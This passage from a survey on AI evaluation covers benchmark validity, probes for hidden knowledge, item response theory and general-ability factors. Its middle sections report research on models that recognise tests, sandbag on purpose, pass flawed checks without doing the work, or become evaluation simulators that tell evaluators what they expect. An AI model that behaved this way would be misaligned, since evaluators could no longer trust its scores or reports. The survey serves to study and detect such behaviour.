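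Several studies have measured how the harness affects results when the model stays the same. In SeekBench, adding worked examples to Qwen's prompt raised its F1 by 2.5 points, enough to match DeepResearcher, which was trained with reinforcement learning. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The same setting barely affected Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2%.

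A harness may also include a simulated user, as in τ-bench's retail tasks, where another model plays the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an experiment on these tasks in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer.

Sometimes reported scores for the same model differ for unknown reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with 63% "from those who measure it". A different harness, different settings or a different set of puzzles could produce such a gap.

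Running every model in the same harness keeps differences between harnesses from affecting the comparison, but that harness may suit some models better than others. Suppose model A scores 70% in one harness and 60% in another, while model B scores 62% and 66%. The ranking reverses between harnesses, and a tester who used only one wouldn't see that. Someone buying a finished agent can avoid the problem by testing it in the harness it comes with.

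### Whether passing means success

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers two requirements for a useful score. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the agent passes the check if and only if it has solved the task.

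Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

| Benchmark | What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An empty response passes when the right action is to change nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, paid programming jobs | An agent can pass without doing the work | An agent can score 100% with no task solved |
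| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | Automatically generated inputs miss faulty code | Scores are 31 points too high |
| WebArena, tasks on websites | Text matching accepts wrong answers, among other problems | Scores are 5.2% too high |

On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that does nothing outscored an agent built on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of them. Some tasks test whether an agent will refuse a request that breaks the rules, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, but the benchmark's check could not distinguish an agent that had read the rules from one that had returned nothing.

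Zhu and colleagues report relative errors of up to 100%, meaning that the error can be as large as the score itself. The clearest example is SWE-Lancer, where an agent could score 100% without completing any of the work. Other flaws lower scores. For example, rate limits on WebArena's websites stopped agents from completing some tasks.

Small flaws in a benchmark can change the rankings when agents' scores are close. On SWE-bench Verified, a program passes if it satisfies a set of tests, which may miss important cases. Zhu and colleagues cite a study that found agents passing without a correct solution on only 5.2% of the tasks, yet 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

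Many of the checklist's remedies take little work. Test makers can run a program that is known to solve every task and look into easy tasks that every agent fails. They should also clear the environment between tasks and keep the answers out of reach. KernelBench had left correct results in the graphics processor's memory, where agents could read them. Running an agent that does nothing is a good additional test, because any points it earns need an explanation.

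A question in a search test fails the first requirement if the agent can answer it from memory or find the answer in a leaked copy of the test. SeekBench therefore removed questions that the agent could answer from memory.

### Do the errors multiply?

Caban argued in August 2026 that flaws at different stages of an agent benchmark compound:

total validity ≤ task validity × simulation validity × judgement validity

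If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the "valid signal", at most 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75) remains. Caban calls this a heuristic, not a theorem, and acknowledges that it assumes the stages fail independently.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose each loss is the share of tasks spoiled at that stage. Then 70% of the tasks are still sound if the same tasks go wrong every time, but only 25% are if different tasks go wrong at each stage. Without knowing how the faults overlap, the product of 42% is neither an upper nor a lower limit. Errors can also cancel out, as when a lenient check offsets impossible tasks.

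The three quantities are also not shares of the same thing, so multiplying them gives a number with no clear meaning. Caban defines task validity by how closely the tasks match an ideal set, simulation validity by how well results with simulated users match those with real ones, and judgement validity by agreement between raters.

Some of the inputs are doubtful too. Caban gives τ-bench's retail tasks a task validity of 0.62 because the do-nothing agent passed 38% of tasks, but that figure comes from the airline tasks. Caban gives SWE-bench 0.59, reporting that better tests changed 41% of leaderboard positions for SWE-bench Verified and 24.4% for a smaller version, SWE-bench Lite. Zhu and colleagues give 24% for Verified, so Caban seems to have swapped the two. In any case, the share of leaderboard positions that changed doesn't measure the share of tasks that are invalid. Using the 5.2%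 of Verified tasks that agents passed without a correct solution would give a validity of about 0.95.

Caban's point about the checking step is stronger and does not depend on the formula. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. The sample was not random, and a few of the papers involved no ratings, so the share may not hold for the whole field. But the three other AI raters that coded the same papers mostly agreed with Caban about which measure, if any, each paper used.

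Three of the four benchmarks in Caban's analysis check results with a fixed rule, such as comparing a database with its expected state. A fixed rule scores the same answer the same way every time, so its consistency is no evidence that it is right. In Caban's example, a rule that checks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is."

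Caban concludes that judgement validity is undefined for such rules, but this follows from defining it as agreement between raters. Testers can still compare a rule's grades with those of people who examine what the agent did, and use the comparison to correct the score, as they would for any other grader. The studies behind the checklist had already done something similar for SWE-bench by writing better tests. Such checks are uncommon, and they can reveal poor agreement. In one comparison that Caban cites, agreement between two people was 0.835, on a scale where 0 is chance. Agreement with each of them was 0.049 for a rule that searched for matching text, 0.567 for a single AI grader and 0.432 for a panel of three AI graders.

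## Knowledge that an agent has but does not report

An agent that answers a question wrongly, or declines to answer, may still know the answer. A different question might have elicited it, or the agent may store the fact but rarely produce it. An agent may also perform below its ability because it treats the situation as a test. A tester has to rule out all of these explanations before concluding that the agent doesn't know.

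### Facts that one question misses

An agent can fail to report something it knows because the answer format is unfamiliar or the subject is obscure. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. When it answered without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. A test of obscure facts therefore tends to understate how much a model has encoded.

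Models also recalled fewer facts when a question reversed the order in which the source text gave them. GPT-5's recall fell from 82.9% to 74%. But when the questions came with answer options, none of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions, so the models could recognise answers that they could not produce.

Letting a model think before it answers can help it report more of what it knows. In models designed to think, this recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues interpret this as evidence that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve stored facts. Even with thinking, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

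An agent may also decline to answer a question when it knows the answer. GPT-5-mini got more SimpleQA questions right when researchers told it to guess, although some of the extra right answers may have been lucky.

### Reading a model's activations

If a model stores a fact but almost never produces it, asking better questions does not help much. Researchers can look for such facts by training a classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

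1. The researchers collect questions with right and wrong answers.
2. The model reads each question together with one answer, and the researchers record its activations at one layer.
3. They train the probe to predict from those activations whether the answer is right.
4. They use the probe to score candidate answers to new questions, and compare its ranking with the model's own.

A common type of probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

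probability that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*.

Gekhman and colleagues used such a probe in their 2025 study of hidden knowledge. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to some way of scoring answers, as

*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

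In the Volvo B58 example, two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probability of producing each answer ranked the right answer above the wrong one in three pairs. Its probability of calling each answer true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activations gives a clearly higher average *K* than any score based on its output probabilities.

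The study covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers drew 1,000 answers from each model to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. If the right answer never came up, they added it to the candidates. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one.

The probe beat all three output-based scores for every model and type of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

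Much of this knowledge was hard to use. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the candidates whenever it was missing would have raised it to 32.0%, but that requires the answer key.

The comparison also favoured the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the output-based scores had no such training. That training covered the same four types of question, so it could explain part of the gap. The researchers tried only three output-based scores, but their definition requires the probe to beat every possible one. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt would bring out some apparently hidden facts.

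Later studies have found similar gaps using different experiments in other settings. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes on a Llama model and a Qwen model chose the right option more often than the models did. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a larger gap on medical cases written by physicians. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.98, which means that a randomly chosen hazardous case had a 98% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing. The model itself flagged only 45.1% of the hazards.

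The medical paper reports a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, calculated by subtracting the share of hazards the model flagged (45.1%) from its AUC (98.2%). These figures measure different things, because AUC depends only on how the cases are ranked, while the share flagged also depends on how readily the model raises an alarm. A model could rank every case correctly and still miss most hazards because its threshold was too high.

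*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that a badly set threshold for answering "yes" can hide much of what a model knows. In the study, a very small Qwen model judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. An internal probe distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96. The model's output probabilities already did so with an AUC of 0.89, and changing the threshold for "yes" raised the model's accuracy to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities was less than 0.01.

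A bad threshold cannot explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because *K* compares rankings, which do not depend on a threshold. The tests by Villuri and colleagues also involved logic and spatial reasoning, not recall. Still, a study that compares a probe only with a model's written answers may count knowledge as hidden when anyone with access to the output probabilities could see it.

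### What else a probe could detect

The main objection to probing is that a probe can pick out right answers without the model knowing them. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task instead of revealing what the model represents. For example, a probe could learn from its training labels that two people are married, and recognise the same couple in a test question that names the other spouse.

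Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by removing training questions that also appeared in the test. For the marriage questions, they made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. A linear probe also helps, because it has little capacity to store facts of its own.

A probe may also predict success by recognising easy questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by using one model's activations to predict whether another model would answer a question correctly. On the full test sets, this worked about as well in most cases as using the answering model's own activations. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicted one model's success usually predicted the other's.

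The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations gave better predictions than the other model's on factual questions, by about 5%, but not on mathematics. This suggests that activations contain a little information about a model's own recall that another model's activations don't. Easy questions are less of a problem for the study of hidden knowledge, because that study ranked answers to the same question, and a question's difficulty cannot favour one of its answers over another.

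Plausibility is harder to rule out, because a right answer often sounds more plausible than a wrong one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. One control is to remove the information that makes an answer right and see whether the probe still works. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, the probe's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.82, so much of the signal came from the conclusions alone. For false conclusions that only swapped who did what to whom, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.59, so in those cases the probe had relied mostly on whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

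Researchers can also train a model on a false claim and then check how a probe classifies it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that probes still classified most implanted claims as false, but could not distinguish the most plausible ones from true claims. The probes may have responded to plausibility rather than truth, or the model may have come to believe those claims.

Probe results can also depend on wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, negated them, changed their word order and translated them. They trained new probes on the altered text, so the probes did not have to transfer between wordings, but the probes still got worse at separating true statements from false ones as the text became less like the models' probable training data. This happened even on MMLU questions the model had answered correctly.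 Because the hidden-knowledge study used one wording per question, its results may not hold for other wordings.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that knows an answer and can produce it could also give a wrong one because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell whether a recorded interaction came from a test or from real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than that company's older ones.

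Other work has found signs that models can recognize tests, without relying only on leading models' statements. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in six open models, with AUCs above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) extends the evidence to 37 open models.

A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about tests unprompted or change its answers because of them. There is some evidence that recognition can affect behaviour, however. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the activity associated with test recognition inside a model, and its behaviour on safety tests changed. Recognising a test could raise or lower a model's scores, since the model might also use that knowledge to cheat.

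Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), earlier experiments showed that leading models can underperform selectively when told to, and that some have done so without being told. None of the studies described here shows a released model deliberately failing ordinary factual questions, so a wrong answer about a football match is more likely to result from failed recall than sandbagging.

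A multiple-choice test can sometimes expose sandbagging. On 100 four-option questions, guessing gives 25 right answers on average, with a standard error of 4.3. An agent that gets only 10 right is about 3.5 standard errors below that average, which is strong evidence that it recognises the right answers and avoids them. But when researchers told small models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. An agent that always picks option B scores about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly, which is the same score guessing gives on average.

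In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the underperforming models' full ability. However, it sometimes improved the normal models too, so improvement after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

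Probes have not solved the problem either. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold beliefs that they did not state. All the detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were told to lie. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

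If an agent may be sandbagging, its score cannot serve as an upper limit on its knowledge. Leaving out guesses,

observed score = share of answers known × (1 − share of those withheld)

An agent that scores 60% could know 60% of the answers and withhold none, know 80% and withhold a quarter of those, or know them all and withhold 40%. More questions would not distinguish these cases. This ambiguity matters most when a developer cites a low score as evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

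### Training an AI to report what it knows

Measuring an AI's knowledge would be simpler if developers could train it to report what it knows. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of how to do this in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is hardest when the AI knows things that its developers cannot check, because they cannot directly reward it for reporting those things correctly.

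In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues stated the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world as a set of variables that influence one another, such as rainfall, temperature and sunshine. A variable is latent for the developers if they cannot observe it directly. The agent uses its own model of how the variables are related to work out the probability of each possible answer.

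An answer is truthful if it matches the real value of the variable, and honest if it matches the value that the agent considers most likely given what it observes. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman and wrongly calls a player offside is honest but not truthful. A solution to the problem is a training method that produces a capable agent whose answers are always honest, including those about latent variables.

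Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent with enough information and a good enough model of the world is honest exactly when it is truthful. The impossibility theorem shows why developers who reward true answers wherever they can check them can still fail to produce honesty.

### Why correct feedback is not enough

Suppose developers train an agent to say whether code is correct, and an engineer who makes no mistakes on the training code checks its answers. The agent could learn to say whether the code works, or it could learn to predict what the engineer will say. Either way, it would get every training answer right. But if new code had a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, an honest agent would call the code faulty, while an agent that predicts the engineer's answer would call it correct.

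Friedl and colleagues call an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict an evaluation simulator. Their theorem has four main premises.

- **The reward follows the evaluator's judgement.** The agent earns a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. The reward cannot depend directly on the truth about variables that the evaluator doesn't observe.
- **The evaluator makes no mistakes in training.** "Give the true answer" and "give the evaluator's answer" therefore earn exactly the same rewards, and an agent following either rule has a perfect record.
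- **The evaluator would make a mistake in some other situation.** The two rules give different answers there, and the simulator gives the evaluator's answer even though its own model of the world favours another.
- **The training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training.** As far as the developers know, it could produce any agent that gives the best possible answers in the training situations.

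A capable agent that always aims to match the evaluator does as well in training as an honest one, because the evaluator is right throughout training. A training method that favors neither may therefore produce the agent that matches the evaluator, and that agent will answer dishonestly where the evaluator is wrong.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not estimate how likely training is to produce a simulator. It also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. An advanced AI might use concepts that people lack, which would make it harder even to define an honest answer.

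The problem gets worse when evaluators make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. A second theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, every fully capable agent is then an evaluation simulator, because matching those mistakes earns more reward than answering honestly. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent cannot predict them.

The theorem would not apply if the evaluator were right in every situation, but people want an AI's knowledge partly because they can't check everything themselves. Better tools would let the evaluator check more answers but would not make it infallible. The reward premise is just as hard to avoid, because developers cannot reward an agent based on facts they cannot observe.

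A realistic solution therefore has to avoid the indifference premise. Developers would need a reason to expect the honest agent rather than the simulator, even though the two behave identically in training. Evidence about how a training method generalises might give them one. They might also base some of the feedback on the agent's activations, as Friedl and colleagues suggest.

Feedback from a probe could be ambiguous in the same way. If people label all of a probe's training examples correctly, the probe could learn to detect either what the agent believes or what people would believe. Developers could try to distinguish the two using questions that a chosen evaluator gets wrong but experts can answer. A probe that matched the experts' answers would be more trustworthy, but it might still fail on questions that no expert can answer.

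## Combining many tests into one estimate

Errors in the answer key, an unfamiliar format or an unlucky set of questions can distort the score on any single test. Because these distortions differ from test to test, researchers often combine many answers, or many whole tests, to estimate a latent ability, which they cannot observe directly but can infer from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

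### From answers to an ability

A percentage score counts every question equally. Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, also allows for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong agents from weak ones. Its two-parameter formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

P(correct) is the chance that the agent answers the question correctly. The agent's ability and the question's difficulty are on the same scale, and when they are equal, the chance is 50%. The question's discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance rises with ability around that point. NIST's mixed model uses the same formula with *a* fixed at 1.

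Suppose question 1 has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, while question 2 has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 3. An agent with an ability of 0.5 has a 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) = 62% chance of answering question 1 correctly and a 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)) = 18% chance of answering question 2 correctly. An agent with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance on both. For each agent, multiplying the chances of a given result on each question gives the probability of that pair of results.

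| Result | If ability is 0.5 | If ability is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 11% | 67% |
| Only question 1 right | 51% | 15% |
| Only question 2 right | 7% | 15% |
| Both wrong | 31% | 3% |

An agent that answers both questions correctly, or only question 2, is more likely to have the higher ability. An agent that answers only question 1 correctly is more likely to have the lower one. Two agents with one right answer each can therefore get different estimates, because this formula weights a right answer in proportion to the question's discrimination, and question 2 counts three times as much as question 1.

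In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so software estimates them together with the abilities and discriminations by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. The analyst also has to choose a unit, and often sets both by giving the abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

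The method can compare agents that took different versions of a test, as long as the versions share enough questions or agents. But it assumes that all the questions measure a single ability, so an agent that knows a lot about law and little about medicine still gets one score.

### Questions that strong models miss

Better models should match a correct answer key more often than weaker ones, so if the weak models match the key and the strong ones don't, the key may be wrong.

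Suppose two weak models match the answer key on a question and two strong ones don't. If the chance of matching the key can never fall as ability rises, the best-fitting curve gives all four models a 50% chance, and the probability of this result is 0.5⁴, or 6%. A falling curve that gives the weak models a 90% chance and the strong ones 10% raises that probability to 0.9⁴, or 66%, about ten times as high.

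Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this comparison into an audit. They added a floor *c*, for lucky guesses, and a ceiling *d*, for the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model:

P(correct) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

They fitted each question twice, with the ceiling at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the question if 0 fitted better. The data covered 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several responses is best, and the others are GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH.

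The audit flagged 874 questions. GPT-5.4 checked the flags by reading arguments from models on both sides and judging whether the answer key was right. Leaving out questions with no single best answer, it found wrong keys in 98% of the 100 most suspicious questions and 95% of the top 200. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions.

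A much simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, came close to the audit. It gave 89% for the top 100 questions and 79% for the top 874. The audit also needs many models. With only seven, its figure for the top 100 fell from 98% to 71%.

GPT-5.4 may share other strong models' mistakes, so these figures could be too high. Land and Bikel removed it from the 114 models and got the same 98%, but that doesn't rule out mistakes common to all strong models. They also reviewed the most suspicious questions by hand and found three common causes of bad labels.

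- **Mechanical rules.** One benchmark plants errors in a response and labels the original as better, but some versions shorten the original until it is useless. Asked for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the "better" response only restates the task, while the "worse" one contains working code.
- **Inherited errors.** A GSM8K question asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The answer is 240, but the key says 150, and the multiple-choice version copied it without even offering 240. Another benchmark copied a wrong key from MMLU-Pro, which gives the length of a falling object's path as 198.7 metres instead of 209.1.
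- **No single answer.** A carriage costs $15 for the first paid hour, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if the later hours are both $30, or $105 if the price keeps doubling.

Only 32 of the 874 flags came from GPQA Diamond, GSM8K and MATH, so the audit's success rate mostly reflects judgements about which response is better. Land and Bikel counted the six GPQA flags as false alarms because experts had validated those questions. Weak models guessed on these questions and strong models agreed on a tempting wrong option, which produces the same pattern as a wrong answer key. A flag is therefore a reason to have an expert check the question before the key is changed.

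The curves also cannot use questions on which every model gives the same answer. On 27 questions, every model that writes answers gave one that differed from the answer key. Land and Bikel examined these questions separately and judged that the key was wrong on 22 and that the other five were a matter of taste.

The flagged questions can also help identify suspicious models. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores responses for use in training, matched 78% of the wrong answer keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included those keys, or its developer may have tuned it to the benchmarks. The training data is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which.

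### Evidence that a score measures knowledge

An estimate can be precise and still measure the wrong ability. Social scientists look for three kinds of evidence that a test measures the intended ability. Tests of the same ability should rank agents similarly (convergent validity). Tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). If a law test agrees with mathematics tests as closely as with other law tests, it may not be measuring knowledge of law in particular. Scores should also predict performance elsewhere, such as how often an agent is right when lawyers use it.

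Benchmark papers often provide none of this. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% gave some evidence of validity, but they counted even an author's suggestion that the design captured what users want as evidence. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. About 78% defined what they were measuring, and nearly half of those definitions were contested.

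Many authors also chose questions because they were easy to obtain. This was the only method for 12.3% of the benchmarks and one of several for another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that keeps the arithmetic simple because it bans calculators. A good score therefore does not show that a model can handle larger numbers. All the review's percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

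In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the first two kinds of evidence directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Knowledge tests ranked the models in similar orders, but their rankings often matched those of reasoning tests just as closely.

The researchers then fitted pairs of tests in two ways, giving each model either one ability score for both tests or a separate score for each. They used each fit to predict answers they had held back. For a knowledge test and a reasoning test, separate scores improved the AUC by only 0.011 on average. The gain was 0.016 for two reasoning tests and 0.002 for two knowledge tests. It was much larger, at 0.062, when one test measured whether models refuse harmful requests and the other measured whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

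Desai and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks do not measure knowledge and reasoning as distinct abilities. The very low figure for pairs of knowledge tests suggests that they share something that reasoning tests lack, but not much. The choice of models may hide more of the difference, because the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the largest will beat the smallest on almost any test.

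Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format also predicted agreement, about twice as strongly as measuring the same ability did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers classified formats only by whether an AI graded the test, measuring the same ability no longer predicted closer agreement. Averaging many tests that share a format would not remove the effect of the format.

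Comparing tests in this way can also reveal that a test may not measure what its name suggests. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlate more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

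### Fifty-nine benchmarks on one scale

The research group Epoch AI applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ECI − difficulty)))

Here each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

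The index can compare two models that never took the same test. If other models took both tests, their results show how much harder one test is than the other. This lets the index cover periods longer than the useful life of any one benchmark. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and says the index covers 264 models.

Epoch AI adjusts the scores before combining them. It sets the score expected from guessing to zero and corrects for known errors. For example, 43% of the problems in most of the first version of FrontierMath were faulty, so Epoch divides a score of 40% by the valid 57% to get 70%. If a model was tested at several settings, Epoch uses only its highest score. This approximates the model's best performance but favours models that had more attempts.

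A more basic limitation of the index as a measure of knowledge is that many of its benchmarks test programming, mathematics or computer use, though it also includes SimpleQA Verified, TriviaQA and MMLU. A high ECI is therefore good evidence of factual knowledge only if factual knowledge is correlated with these other abilities.

Models that do well on one benchmark often do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. It also cautions that correlations look higher when the models were released years apart, because newer models do better at almost everything.

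In the launch results of AA-Omniscience, models' net scores did not always match their general ability. Jackson and colleagues compared the net scores with Artificial Analysis' own general index, which combined ten tests at the time. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the general index but had poor net scores because they gave so many wrong answers. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, although both scored higher on the general index.

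One reason is that most of the ten tests, unlike the net score, did not penalise wrong guesses. General scores may still help predict factual reliability across all 36 models despite these exceptions, but someone who relies on a general index to choose between two particular models could easily pick the less reliable one.

### Whether general ability is real

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many tests. With one factor,

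test score = loading × factor + error specific to the test

A test's loading on a factor is how strongly the test depends on that factor. Studies of language models disagree about how many factors there are. Kearns recounts that Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, using 29 models, and labelled them reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation among 591 models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflict to differences in the studies' tests and models.

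The first evidence for a real general ability is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between tests was 0.56 in the first study and 0.73 in the second. A single factor also explained most of the differences between models after researchers had fine-tuned them for each test. A general ability is also useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues summarised seven benchmarks in three numbers, the first of which explained about 80% of the variation. Forecasts based on these numbers predicted performance on other tasks better than forecasts based on model size or training computation.

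The main objection is that such a factor may only reflect model size. If knowledge and reasoning each correlate at 0.9 with size and are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. Factor analysis will then find a strong "general ability", even though the two are uncorrelated among models of the same size.

Kearns tested this idea on 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared and rose with model size. Kearns then built a "structured capabilities" model with two steps:

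ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed task score = sum of (loading × ability) + error specific to the task

The transformation lets scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In this model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size.

The results don't fully support this conclusion, because the new model made two changes at once: it used an S-shaped curve and allowed for size. When Kearns kept the curve but left out size, the factors came out almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. Much of the agreement between tasks also remained after allowing for size, with the average correlation falling only from 0.64 to 0.48.

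Kearns also checked whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the estimation. For each task in turn, Kearns used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to fit the relationship between the abilities and the task scores, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the method of Ruan and colleagues and 3.561 for a prediction from model size alone. The improvement over Ruan's method was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one of the 19 tasks accounted for 70% of it.

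Measuring several abilities predicts a model's performance much better than knowing its size, but it remains unclear how best to divide up those abilities. Analysts can rotate a set of factors, which redistributes the shared variation among them without changing how well they fit the data. So the fit alone cannot show whether models have one broad ability and some minor ones or several related abilities of similar importance.

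A factor that predicts well need not reflect a single cause inside a model. Developers tend to improve training data, computation and methods together, which could raise separate abilities at the same time. An experiment could help distinguish these explanations by training a model only on mathematics and testing whether its recall of history also improves. If it does, the abilities share a cause inside the model. If recall stays the same, the correlation between the abilities across models more likely comes from how developers build the models.

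Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension approximates the scores in Epoch's data well, but that a second, named after Anthropic's Claude models, remains after removing the first. A model's general score is therefore a reasonable first guess at its factual knowledge, but a direct test of knowledge should take precedence when the two disagree.

### Equal steps and equal gains

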